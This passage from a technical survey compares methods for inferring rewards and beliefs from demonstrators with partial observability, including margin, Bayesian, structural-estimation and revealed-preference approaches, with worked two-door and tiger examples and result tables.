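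Σ_l Σ_t [ log O(o_t^(l)|s_t; θ) + log π(a_t|b_t^(l); θ) ],

where l numbers the samples, and θ now includes the demonstrator's assumptions about the world as well as its reward.

One step in their derivation looks wrong. They leave out the term for belief updates, on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the parameters once the beliefs have been sampled. But in their model, the parameters and the observations together determine the belief. Changing the assumed accuracy of a sound from 0.85 to 0.80 also changes the belief after it, so a sampled belief of 0.85 becomes impossible. A learner can avoid this problem by sampling only the observations and recalculating the beliefs for each new set of parameters.

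### Experts who know the true model

One way to limit the ambiguity is to assume that the demonstrator's model of the world is correct, even though the learner doesn't know that model. Makino and Takeuchi (2012) study this case in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*. Their learner records the demonstrator's observations and actions, and has to estimate some of the POMDP's probabilities along with the reward.

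The probability of an episode is still the product of P(A||O) and P(O||A), but both factors now depend on unknown parameters. The observations provide evidence about the world, and so do the actions, because an expert who listens only once before opening a door presumably knows that the sound is reliable. The expert in this model chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where β controls the randomness and Q is an ordinary optimal value, computed with a maximum instead of log-sum-exp.

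The learner has to solve the POMDP again for every candidate set of parameters. Makino and Takeuchi use two search methods. The first searches locally for the most probable set of parameters, so it may miss the best one. It needs no gradients, which are awkward to compute because the beliefs change along with the parameters. The second draws a random sample of plausible parameter sets by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It can reach any desired accuracy but takes much longer.

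The experiments tested the methods on a tiger problem with four unknowns, using 100 simulated demonstrations of 100 steps each, with about 22 episodes per demonstration. For comparison, two other methods estimated the probabilities from the observations alone, ignoring the reasons for the expert's actions. The table gives the root mean squared errors for the local search and for the better of these two methods.

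| Unknown | True value | Error, observations only | Error, observations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger is on the left | 0.6 | 0.091 | 0.059 |
| Hear left when it is on the left | 0.85 | 0.145 | 0.048 |
| Hear right when it is on the right | 0.85 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| Reward for meeting the tiger | −100 | | 22.3 |

Using the expert's reasons reduced the error in the two hearing probabilities by almost two-thirds. The resulting policy earned an average reward of 1.09, compared with 1.15 for the expert and −0.13 for the better method without reasons. That method couldn't estimate the reward, which probably explains part of the difference between the policies.

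The tiger's reward was much harder to recover. On average, the local search estimated it at about −82, which was too mild, and slightly underestimated the accuracy of the sounds. The learner's starting assumptions are a more likely cause of both errors than the reward-belief trade-off, which should have paired a lower accuracy with a more severe penalty. Those assumptions were centred on a penalty of −50 and an accuracy that was too low, and 100 steps of data did not fully overcome them.

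Makino and Takeuchi's second task was a dialogue system that sells tickets, with 192 hidden states and 15 unknown parameters. The local search again did better than using observations alone but did not match the expert. They suggest that the 40-second limit on solving each candidate POMDP may have disturbed the search. They didn't try sampling because it would have taken too much computation. All 15 unknowns were probabilities, not rewards, so this experiment doesn't test joint inference.

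It is reasonable to assume that some experts know the true model, but both experiments were set up so that the expert did. If the expert is wrong about the model, the observations will move the estimated accuracy towards its real value and the mistake will distort the estimated reward, as in the example where a gap of 6 became 3.4.

### Demonstrators with mistaken models

Inverse rational control drops this assumption. It assumes instead that the demonstrator acts optimally under its own model of the world, which may be wrong, and estimates that model together with the reward. Neuroscientists developed the method to study animals whose behaviour looks suboptimal to the experimenter but might make sense given what the animals believe.

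In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tested their method on a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and coloured lights give unreliable clues about whether it is there. The animal can travel between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. The learner observes the colours and the actions but not the animal's beliefs. It is given the structure of the task but has to estimate the probabilities the animal assumes and the costs the animal attaches to its actions.

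Wu and colleagues divide the range of possible beliefs into bins and use EM to estimate which bin the animal's belief falls in at each step. They also let the belief drift at random between neighbouring bins, so that a small change in the parameters no longer makes a belief impossible, which was the difficulty in Kwon and colleagues' derivation. They assume that the animal usually but not always takes the best action, partly because a policy that always does so has no useful gradient.

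The simulated animal's model was deliberately wrong. For instance, it expected food to appear in the first box with probability 0.2 per step, when the true probability was 0.15. After 5,000 steps, the learner approximately recovered the animal's assumptions and costs, and its estimates of the animal's beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones.

The remaining errors follow the pattern in the two-door table. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did. That alone would have made it press the button too often, but the fit also gave it a larger penalty for pressing. In simulation, the fitted animal chose each action about as often as the original and waited about as long between presses. A close match in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the individual parameters are right. Wu and colleagues attribute the parameter errors to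 limited data and expect more data to reduce them, which is plausible in this task because the animal makes many decisions under varied beliefs.

Bins are impractical when states and actions are continuous. Daptardar and colleagues, and then Kwon and colleagues, instead train a neural network on the whole family of problems. The network takes the belief and the parameters as inputs and returns an action. Each training episode uses a new random set of parameters, so the network learns how agents with different rewards and assumptions would behave. An extended Kalman filter tracks each agent's belief, which it approximates by a Gaussian.

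Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once. The learner can then evaluate any candidate by changing the network's inputs, without solving a new forward problem at each gradient step.

Both groups used a task from experiments in which animals catch virtual fireflies. A target flashes on the ground, and the agent has to steer to its location and stop there. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to estimate its position from the apparent motion of the ground. Kwon and colleagues simulated 500 trials of 5 to 15 steps each and report that the estimated parameters closely matched the true ones. With fewer trials, the likelihood surface was rougher and its peak was farther from the true parameters. They did not compare the method with alternatives because they knew of none that could solve the same problem.

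Kwon and colleagues define a policy that always takes the best action. Taken literally, this policy would give zero probability to any recorded action that differed even slightly from the best one, so the learner presumably has to allow for some noise in the actions.

A more serious limitation is that the agents in these tests came from the family that the learner was searching. Daptardar and colleagues generated their demonstrations with the trained policies, so any mistakes the network made would have been in both the demonstrations and the model. They acknowledge that a real animal may not belong to the family. In a talk abstract, Pitkow describes a stronger test, in which the researchers trained a separate artificial neural network to forage and then inferred its "rational thoughts" from its behaviour. Pitkow reports that they recovered the neural properties that implemented those thoughts,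 but the abstract gives no figures for how accurately they inferred the network's rewards.

### Actions that leave no record

A film of someone reaching for a cup shows where the hand goes but not the commands the brain sends to the muscles. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) infer cost functions and noise levels from such data. The learner sees the sequence of states but not the demonstrator's observations or actions.

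The demonstrator's state and belief together form a Markov process, but the states alone do not, because the next state also depends on the belief, which the learner cannot see. The learner can therefore keep a probability distribution over the demonstrator's belief and update it after every movement.

Take the boat in the fog, one decision before the last. The demonstrator moves it by −0.6 times the estimated position on average, with a variance of 0.2, and the current adds a variance of 1. Suppose the learner thinks that the demonstrator's estimate is 4 metres to the right of the buoy, with a variance of 1. It then expects the boat to move 2.4 metres to the left, with a variance of

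0.6² × 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.56.

If the boat actually moves 4 metres to the left, the learner infers that the demonstrator probably thought the boat was farther out than the learner had guessed, and raises its guess of the demonstrator's estimate to 4.6 metres. The learner multiplies the likelihood by the probability density of the observed movement. It then passes the revised guess through the demonstrator's Kalman filter, allowing for the demonstrator's next reading, which the learner cannot observe, and repeats the calculation for the next movement.

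For nonlinear problems, Straub and colleagues replace the equations of motion with linear approximations around the recorded path. This requires a rough value for each action, so they calculate the action that would have produced the observed movement if there were no noise. They use these values only for the approximation, not as data. Because the learner starts from a path the demonstrator took, it needs only one backward and one forward pass to evaluate a set of parameters. Fitting took an average of 0.5 to 2.5 minutes, depending on the task.

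The model applies the maximum causal entropy policy to the estimated state, with separate terms for sensory and motor noise. The standard method attributes all unexplained variation to randomness in the choices, whereas this model is meant to estimate how much came from sensory noise, motor noise and the choices themselves.

That isn't always possible. In the boat problem, the learner inferred the overall size of the penalties from the variance of the moves. If it can't see the moves and doesn't know the strength of the current, different penalties could explain the same data. At the last decision, doubling both penalties lowers the variance of the move from 1/4 to 1/8, and adding 1/8 to the variance of the current then gives the boat's final position the same distribution as before. In Straub and colleagues' tasks, motor noise grows with the size of the action, so the learner has one way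 to distinguish it from other noise.

The evaluation used 50 simulated trajectories for each of 100 sets of parameters in four tasks. The unknown parameters were the cost of effort, the cost of the final velocity, the motor noise and the observation noise. The baseline was a maximum causal entropy model that assumed the demonstrator saw the full state and took the rough action estimates as data. The errors are medians, relative to the true values.

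| Task | Full-sight baseline | Straub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Walking to a target | 1.99 | 0.31 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 2.21 | 0.12 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3.82 | 0.41 |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of assuming that the demonstrator saw the full state. The baseline also used estimated actions, and the medians include noise parameters that it had no good way to represent. When Straub and colleagues gave the baseline the true actions in the reaching task, its noise estimates were still poor.

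The method can be inaccurate when its approximations are poor. In the two-door problem, for example, a Gaussian belief about the prize would be centred between the doors, where the prize cannot be. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results whenever beliefs have several peaks, and suggest using particles instead. They also warn that with many unknown parameters, the search may stop at a local optimum, or several sets of parameters may explain the data equally well.

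Their last experiment comes closest to the question of why someone listens at a door. An agent in a dark room has to reach a target, and it can judge its position more accurately near a light on the other side of the room. It goes to the light first, either to find out where it is or because it likes the light. In the example they present, the agent doesn't like the light. Their method recovers this and attributes the detour to poor vision, while the baseline, which assumes the agent has full sight, infers that the agent wants to be on that side of the room.

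A wider test in Straub and colleagues' appendix, across 100 sets of parameters, gave weaker support for the new method. The two methods estimated the liking for light about equally well, and the baseline was better at locating the target. Only the estimates of visual noise clearly favoured the new method. In most of these sets the agent did like the light, so a baseline that explained every detour by liking would often have been partly right. The strength of the liking may also be hard to infer from the agent's path, because in their simulations an agent that already visits the light for information follows almost the same path when a liking for light is added.

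## How other methods for partially observable problems differ

The maximum causal entropy model gives every action some probability, so no single odd choice can rule out a reward. Other methods also infer rewards from demonstrators who cannot see the state, but they account for odd choices differently or not at all.

### Rewards that make a given policy optimal

Choi and Kim assume that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. In the simpler of their two settings, the learner is given the demonstrator's policy as a finite-state controller, which assigns one action to each memory state, or node. Engineers who designed a dialogue system by hand would have such a controller without knowing which reward it maximises.

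The expected reward of a fixed policy is linear in the reward function. The condition that the controller does at least as well as some alternative is therefore a linear inequality, and it rules out some of the possible rewards. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-door problem with two decisions always listens and then opens the indicated door. Listening first must be at least as good as opening a door at once, and opening the indicated door must be at least as good as listening again:

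θ_3 + 0.85θ_1 + 0.15θ_2 ≥ 0.5θ_1 + 0.5θ_2

0.85θ_1 + 0.15θ_2 ≥ θ_3.

The indicated door must also be at least as good as the other one, which requires θ_1 ≥ θ_2. With door weights of 2 and −4, any listening weight from −2.1 to 1.1 satisfies all three conditions, so the demonstrator may dislike or enjoy listening.

Larger problems have too many alternative policies to check, so Choi and Kim consider only small changes to the controller. In their Heaven/Hell problem, an agent has to reach heaven without knowing which of two places it is, but a priest elsewhere on the map can tell it. The best controller has 18 nodes, and there are 11 possible observations. Changing the action at one node, along with the node that follows each observation, still gives 4.6 × 10^15 alternatives. The witness theorem, which Kaelbling and colleagues proved for ordinary planning, shows that changing the response to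 one observation at a time is usually enough. That leaves 3,260 alternatives, and the learner found a reward in about six seconds.

The resulting conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because they cover only the nodes and beliefs that the controller reaches.

### Choosing the reward with the largest margin

A reward of zero satisfies every inequality, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing a reward. Choi and Kim use a linear programme that maximises the total margin minus a penalty for non-zero rewards. The total margin is the sum of the amounts by which the controller outperforms each alternative.

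In the two-door problem, the total margin over all changes to a single action is 3.8θ_1 − 1.8θ_2. The listening weight cancels out because raising it makes listening first look better and stopping after one sound look worse by the same amount. If each weight must lie between −4 and 4 and the penalty is small, the learner returns (4, −4, 0).

These weights explain the demonstrations, but they could lead to poor decisions in a longer problem. With four decisions, an agent using the inferred weights would listen again after the first sound, because those weights put no penalty on listening, while an agent maximising the true reward would open the indicated door.

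Choi and Kim's learner also gave listening a reward of zero in the tiger problem, where the true reward is −1. The mistake is harmless there because play never ends, so subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In the two-door problem, opening a door ends the episode, so the same subtraction would penalise each extra listen.

Choi and Kim evaluate a learned reward by finding its best policy and scoring that policy with the true reward. They don't compare the learned and true rewards directly because a smaller difference between rewards can lead to a worse policy. In the tiger problem, for example, lowering the reward for the good door from 10 to 5.68 doesn't affect the best policy. Raising the reward for listening from −1 to 3.05 is a slightly smaller change by the usual distance measure, but it reduces the value of the resulting policy from 1.93 to 1.02.

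By this standard, the learned reward was as good as the true one in four of the five benchmark problems. The exception was Rock Sample, in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect. The policy for the learned reward earned about 7.7, compared with the expert's 21.1. The learned reward still satisfied the inequalities, because the expert's policy was also optimal under it. Choi and Kim suspect that the margin rule chose the wrong reward from those that satisfied the inequalities.

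A learned reward can also produce the right policy while misrepresenting the expert's goals. In Heaven/Hell, the true reward depends only on reaching heaven or hell, but the learned reward assigns reward to moves along the expert's route, which passes the priest. It therefore seems to represent visiting the priest as one of the expert's goals rather than as a way to get information.

### Margins from recorded beliefs

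When the learner has recorded actions and observations but not the controller, it can use Bayes' rule to reconstruct the beliefs. Choi and Kim then choose reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by as much as possible, solve the POMDP for those weights to find another policy to compare, and repeat.

The experiments tested three ways of choosing the weights. The first compares values at every recorded belief. The second compares feature expectations, with a limit on the length of the weight vector. The third approximates the second by a geometric projection, which takes less computation per step. The table shows the true value of the final policies, learned from 2,000 trajectories per problem.

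| Problem | Features | Expert | Comparing values | Comparing features | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Heaven/Hell | 5 | 8.64 | 8.49 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 8.64 | 5.70 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Rock Sample | 11 | 21.11 | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 |
| Rock Sample | 1,024 | 21.11 | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

Comparing values was the least reliable method. Choi and Kim say this is because very different weights can produce almost the same values. Comparing features needed the fewest trajectories in the tiger problem.

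Choi and Kim built the small feature sets by grouping states and actions with equal true rewards, which makes the results with few features less impressive. With a separate feature for almost every state and action in Rock Sample, all three methods did worse and took about four to nine hours. On average, 79% of the computing time went to solving POMDPs, so this method has much the same bottleneck as maximum causal entropy.

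### What happens to margins when people make mistakes

Choi and Kim generated all their demonstrations from optimal policies. If demonstrators make mistakes, there may be no reward except zero that makes them optimal. This is true of the 100 demonstrations of the two-door problem used earlier. They have the same feature expectations as a mixture of four plans: 25% open a door at once, 62% listen and follow the sound, 1% listen and open the other door, and 12% listen twice. For any weights other than zero, at least one of these plans has a higher expected reward than the mixture.

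When no weights give the demonstrators a positive margin, the method that compares features stops, but it still returns the weights whose best policy has feature expectations closest to the demonstrators'. Here the closest policy is to listen and follow the sound, which is also the best policy under the true weights. It would still be the closest if the true weights were a quarter as large and the demonstrators followed the sound only about half the time.

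If the aim is to find a sensible policy, the learner may not need a model of the demonstrator's mistakes. A margin method can then use an ordinary POMDP solver instead of computing soft values. Margin methods also suit deterministic demonstrators, such as a hand-written dialogue system, because they keep the weights bounded. With maximum causal entropy, the weights would grow without limit.

The drawback is that the learner ignores the information in the demonstrator's mistakes. A demonstrator who almost never opens the wrong door probably cares more about avoiding it than one who often does, but the closest plan is the same for both. The answer then depends more on the penalty and the limits on the weights than on the data. The closest policy also isn't always good. Maximum margin planning, for example, produced poor controllers in the helicopter simulator.

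Choi and Kim themselves suggest replacing the margin rule with Bayesian or maximum entropy methods. I expect the margin rule to work best for engineered systems and maximum causal entropy to work best for people, but none of the experiments described here compares them on the same hidden-state demonstrations.

### A distribution over beliefs and desires

A Bayesian learner keeps every explanation that fits and gives each a probability. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) use this approach in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* to model how people interpret one another's behaviour. In one of their scenarios, a student walks past a food truck to see what is parked around the corner, finds a second truck, and turns back to the first. An observer can explain the detour by inferring both that the student preferred a third truck, which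 wasn't there, and that the student thought it might be around the corner.

The learner starts with a prior over combinations of reward and belief. It multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the recorded actions and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a learner in the two-door problem considers two reward gaps between the doors and two accuracies that the demonstrator might assume, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The average door weight is −1 and the listening weight is −0.5 throughout. The third column of the table shows the probabilities after one episode in which the demonstrator listened and followed the sound, and the last column shows them after the 100 demonstrations.

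| Assumed accuracy | Gap | After one episode | After 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6 | 24.5% | 50% |
| 0.675 | 12 | 24.5% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 12 | 37.0% | Almost 0 |
| 0.675 | 6 | 13.9% | Almost 0 |

No number of such episodes can distinguish the first two rows. A method that returns a single answer might report either one without flagging the ambiguity. The Bayesian learner reports both, but their relative probabilities come entirely from the prior. If the prior made the first row three times as likely as the second, the learner would end up assigning them 75% and 25%.

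The Bayesian approach needs a likelihood for imperfect choices. If it uses the soft policy and a flat prior, its most probable weights are the maximum causal entropy weights. Many Bayesian models instead use Makino and Takeuchi's rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's ordinary value. This rule describes someone who may make a mistake now but expects to choose perfectly afterwards. With β = 1, it matches the soft policy at the last decision but not at earlier ones. In the two-door problem, the ordinary value of listening first is 0.6 and the soft value is 0.796, so the rule predicts listening 71% of the time instead of 75%.

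Every candidate needs its own POMDP solution, as in Makino and Takeuchi's method. With ten candidate values for each of the three weights and for the accuracy, there would be 10,000 POMDPs to solve.

### Hidden reasons instead of mistakes

Structural estimation, the economists' version of the problem, attributes the soft policy to hidden random rewards, or shocks, which Chang and colleagues add to each action. Under this explanation, a demonstrator who opens the door opposite the sound does so partly because of the hidden reward for that action.

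With mean-zero shocks, the predictions match those of maximum causal entropy, but a demonstrator who makes mistakes and knows it would behave differently. After one sound, the soft policy has an expected reward of 0.78, and its entropy adds 0.51. The demonstrator gains this 0.51 if the randomness comes from shocks, because it can choose whichever action turns out to have a good shock, but not if the randomness comes from mistakes. A demonstrator who foresaw those mistakes would value listening first at only 0.28 and do so 64% of the time.

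The two explanations also predict different responses to offers of help. Suppose an assistant offers to open the indicated door whenever the demonstrator has heard one sound, which gives an expected reward of 1.1. A demonstrator who makes mistakes should accept, because the offer is an improvement of 0.32, but one with hidden reasons should refuse, because the offer is worth 0.20 less than choosing freely. Whether people accept such offers could therefore help show which explanation is right.

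Chang and colleagues estimate the dynamics as well as the reward. Their log-likelihood is the sum of a term for the observations and one for the actions. They first fit the transition and observation probabilities to the observations, then hold these fixed while fitting the reward to the actions. This is simpler than a joint fit, but the first stage doesn't use what the actions reveal about the dynamics. That information greatly improved the estimates in Makino and Takeuchi's tiger experiment. Because the likelihood isn't concave in general, Chang and colleagues guarantee convergence only to a stationary point.

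They prove that the data determine the reward and the hidden dynamics if the learner knows the starting belief, the number of hidden states, the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the reward for one reference action. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator's model of the world is correct, which rules out the ambiguity in the Bayesian example.

The starting belief must also distinguish the hidden states. In the two-door problem, the starting belief is 0.5 for each door, so sounds that are right 85% of the time produce sequences with the same probabilities as sounds that are right 15% of the time. An error in the assumed starting belief matters less in long records.

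Chang and colleagues applied their method to bus engine replacement. The hidden state is whether an engine is in good or bad condition, and the manager sees only its mileage. They first simulated 3,000 buses for 100 months each, and their method recovered every reward parameter to within about 0.012. A model that treated mileage as the full state fitted much worse, with a log-likelihood of about −301,750 compared with −262,973.

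On real records of buses with 1975 engines, allowing for a hidden engine condition raised the log-likelihood from −4,495 to −3,819. By these estimates, an engine with 300,000 miles costs about $28 a month to maintain if it is in good condition and $120 if it is in bad condition, in 1985 dollars. However, the standard error of the estimate for a good engine is as large as the estimate.

The better fit is also weaker evidence about the reward than it appears. The likelihood covers both monthly mileage and replacement decisions, and each bus's mileage was strongly correlated from month to month. A hidden condition explains that correlation, so much of the improvement may come from predicting mileage rather than the manager's choices.

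### Testing whether any reward fits

The methods above assume that some reward explains the behaviour, and then look for it. Economists can check this assumption first with a revealed-preference test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies such tests to sensors such as radars, where an observer wants to know whether a device is optimising anything.

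In the basic version, a shopper buys one apple and two loaves for 5 in a week when apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2. Two apples and one loaf would have cost only 4, so the shopper must prefer the first basket, assuming that more is always better. The next week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and one loaf for 5, when the first basket would have cost 4. The shopper now seems to prefer the second basket, so no utility function can explain both purchases.

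Afriat's theorem turns this idea into a complete test. Let α_k be the prices at purchase k and β_k the quantities bought. Some increasing utility function explains all N purchases if and only if there are numbers φ_k and λ_k > 0 such that

φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k α_k · (β_s − β_k) for every pair of purchases k and s.

Here φ_k is the utility of basket k, and λ_k converts money into utility. A linear programme with 2N unknowns can check the inequalities, and every solution gives a utility function that fits. Krishnamurthy argues that the learner should keep the whole set of solutions rather than choose one, because any increasing transformation of a utility function explains the same purchases.

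When a demonstrator has a limited view, a choice that looks inconsistent may come from poor information. Krishnamurthy's second chapter covers Bayesian agents that also choose how accurately to observe, at a cost the analyst doesn't know. The analyst can still test such an agent. Suppose a correct answer pays 2 on Mondays and 1 on Tuesdays, and the demonstrator is right 60% of the time on Mondays and 90% on Tuesdays. The expected total is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.1. Swapping the two levels of attention would give 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.4 for the same total cost of attention, whatever that cost is. So no cost of attention can explain the behaviour if the demonstrator values the payments as stated.

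The same chapter covers agents that decide when to stop collecting observations, which is the demonstrator's problem at the two doors. For these agents, the aim is to reconstruct the costs of continuing and of stopping.

These tests need choices from several situations that differ in known ways, such as in prices or payments. With a single situation and an unrestricted reward, almost any behaviour passes. Exact tests also reject anyone who makes occasional mistakes, including the 100 two-door demonstrators, so Krishnamurthy develops statistical versions for noisy measurements of the agent's actions.

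Maximum causal entropy has the opposite weakness. It can match any achievable feature expectations, so a match is not evidence that the model is right. The learner has to check predictions that the fit doesn't guarantee, such as whether demonstrators who immediately open a door choose left and right equally often.

### When only the learner's view is limited

Some related methods assume that the demonstrator sees the true state and only the learner lacks information. The learner may miss parts of the demonstration, like the robot that hides from a patrol in Bogert and Doshi's work, or it may have noisy evidence for every step. In Kitani and colleagues' hidden Markov decision process, the learner receives an observation that depends on the demonstrator's state. Shahryari and Doshi's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* lets the observation depend on the action too, so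 that the hidden robot can also use the sound of the patrol's movements. In *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, a radio tower tracks a fugitive who knows exactly where he is. The hidden variable in all these cases is the demonstrator's trajectory, and the learner uses expectation-maximisation to average over the possible ones. These methods don't help in the two-door example, where the prize is hidden from the demonstrator, because they would still explain the listening as the choice of someone who knew where the prize was.

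### A common framework

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, provide a framework that covers most of these methods. A planner takes a problem and some parameters, such as a reward, and produces behaviour. An inverse planner takes behaviour and estimates the parameters. Applying the inverse planner to recorded behaviour, and then the planner to the estimated parameters, gives a version of the behaviour that the planner can produce, which they call a projection. The analyst chooses which parameters to fix in advance, as a standard of good behaviour, and which to learn.

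Methods differ in how they treat the demonstrator's recognition policy, which turns observations into beliefs, and its decision policy, which turns beliefs into actions. Choi and Kim assume both are ideal and learn only the reward. Chang and colleagues fix the recognition policy as Bayes' rule, let the choices vary, and learn the reward and the dynamics. Bayesian belief-desire inference and inverse rational control also let the demonstrator's model of the world be wrong. A revealed-preference test checks whether the planner could have produced the recorded behaviour exactly. If it could, the projection needn't change that behaviour.

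Jarrett and colleagues classify maximum entropy methods as applying only to visible states, although Ziebart and colleagues had already used one for the mechanic. Jarrett and colleagues' own example, inverse bounded rational control, allows for partial observability. It subtracts three penalties from the expected reward: one for departing from a default way of choosing actions, one for departing from a default model of the world, and one for departing from a default way of updating beliefs. It can therefore describe someone whose beliefs are biased as well as someone whose choices are noisy.

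If only the penalty on actions remains and the default is a uniform choice, the penalty at each decision is log|A| minus the entropy of the policy. The model then matches maximum causal entropy when episodes have a fixed length. In the two-door problem, however, the extra log 3 makes every further decision less attractive, and the probability of listening first falls from 75% to 50%. An analyst who switches between these models should therefore expect to infer a different listening weight from the same data.

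The table compares the methods by what they assume, need and return.

| Method | What the demonstrator knows | Why choices vary | Data and model needed | What it returns | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | Its full history and the correct model | The policy is as random as the features allow | Observations, actions, features and the POMDP | One set of weights and a probabilistic policy | A soft POMDP at every gradient step |
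| Maximum margin | Its full history and the correct model | No mistakes allowed | The POMDP, with either a controller or observations, actions and features | One reward, chosen by its margin | One linear programme for a controller; repeated POMDPs for recorded beliefs |
| Bayesian inference | Its full history and a model that may be wrong | Noise in the choices | Actions, a prior, and observations or a model of them | A distribution over rewards and beliefs | A POMDP for every candidate |
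| Structural estimation | Its full history, the correct model and private shocks | Reasons the learner cannot see | Observations, actions, the number of states and the reward for one action | One reward and the dynamics | A soft POMDP at every gradient step |
| Revealed-preference tests | Varies; it may choose its own information | None in exact tests; measurement noise in statistical ones | Choices from several situations with known differences | Whether any utility fits, and the set that does | A linear programme in the basic version |
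| Methods for a learner with a limited view | The true state | The same as in the visible-state model | A partial or noisy record, and a model of the learner's sensor if it is noisy | One set of weights | An average over possible trajectories in every round |
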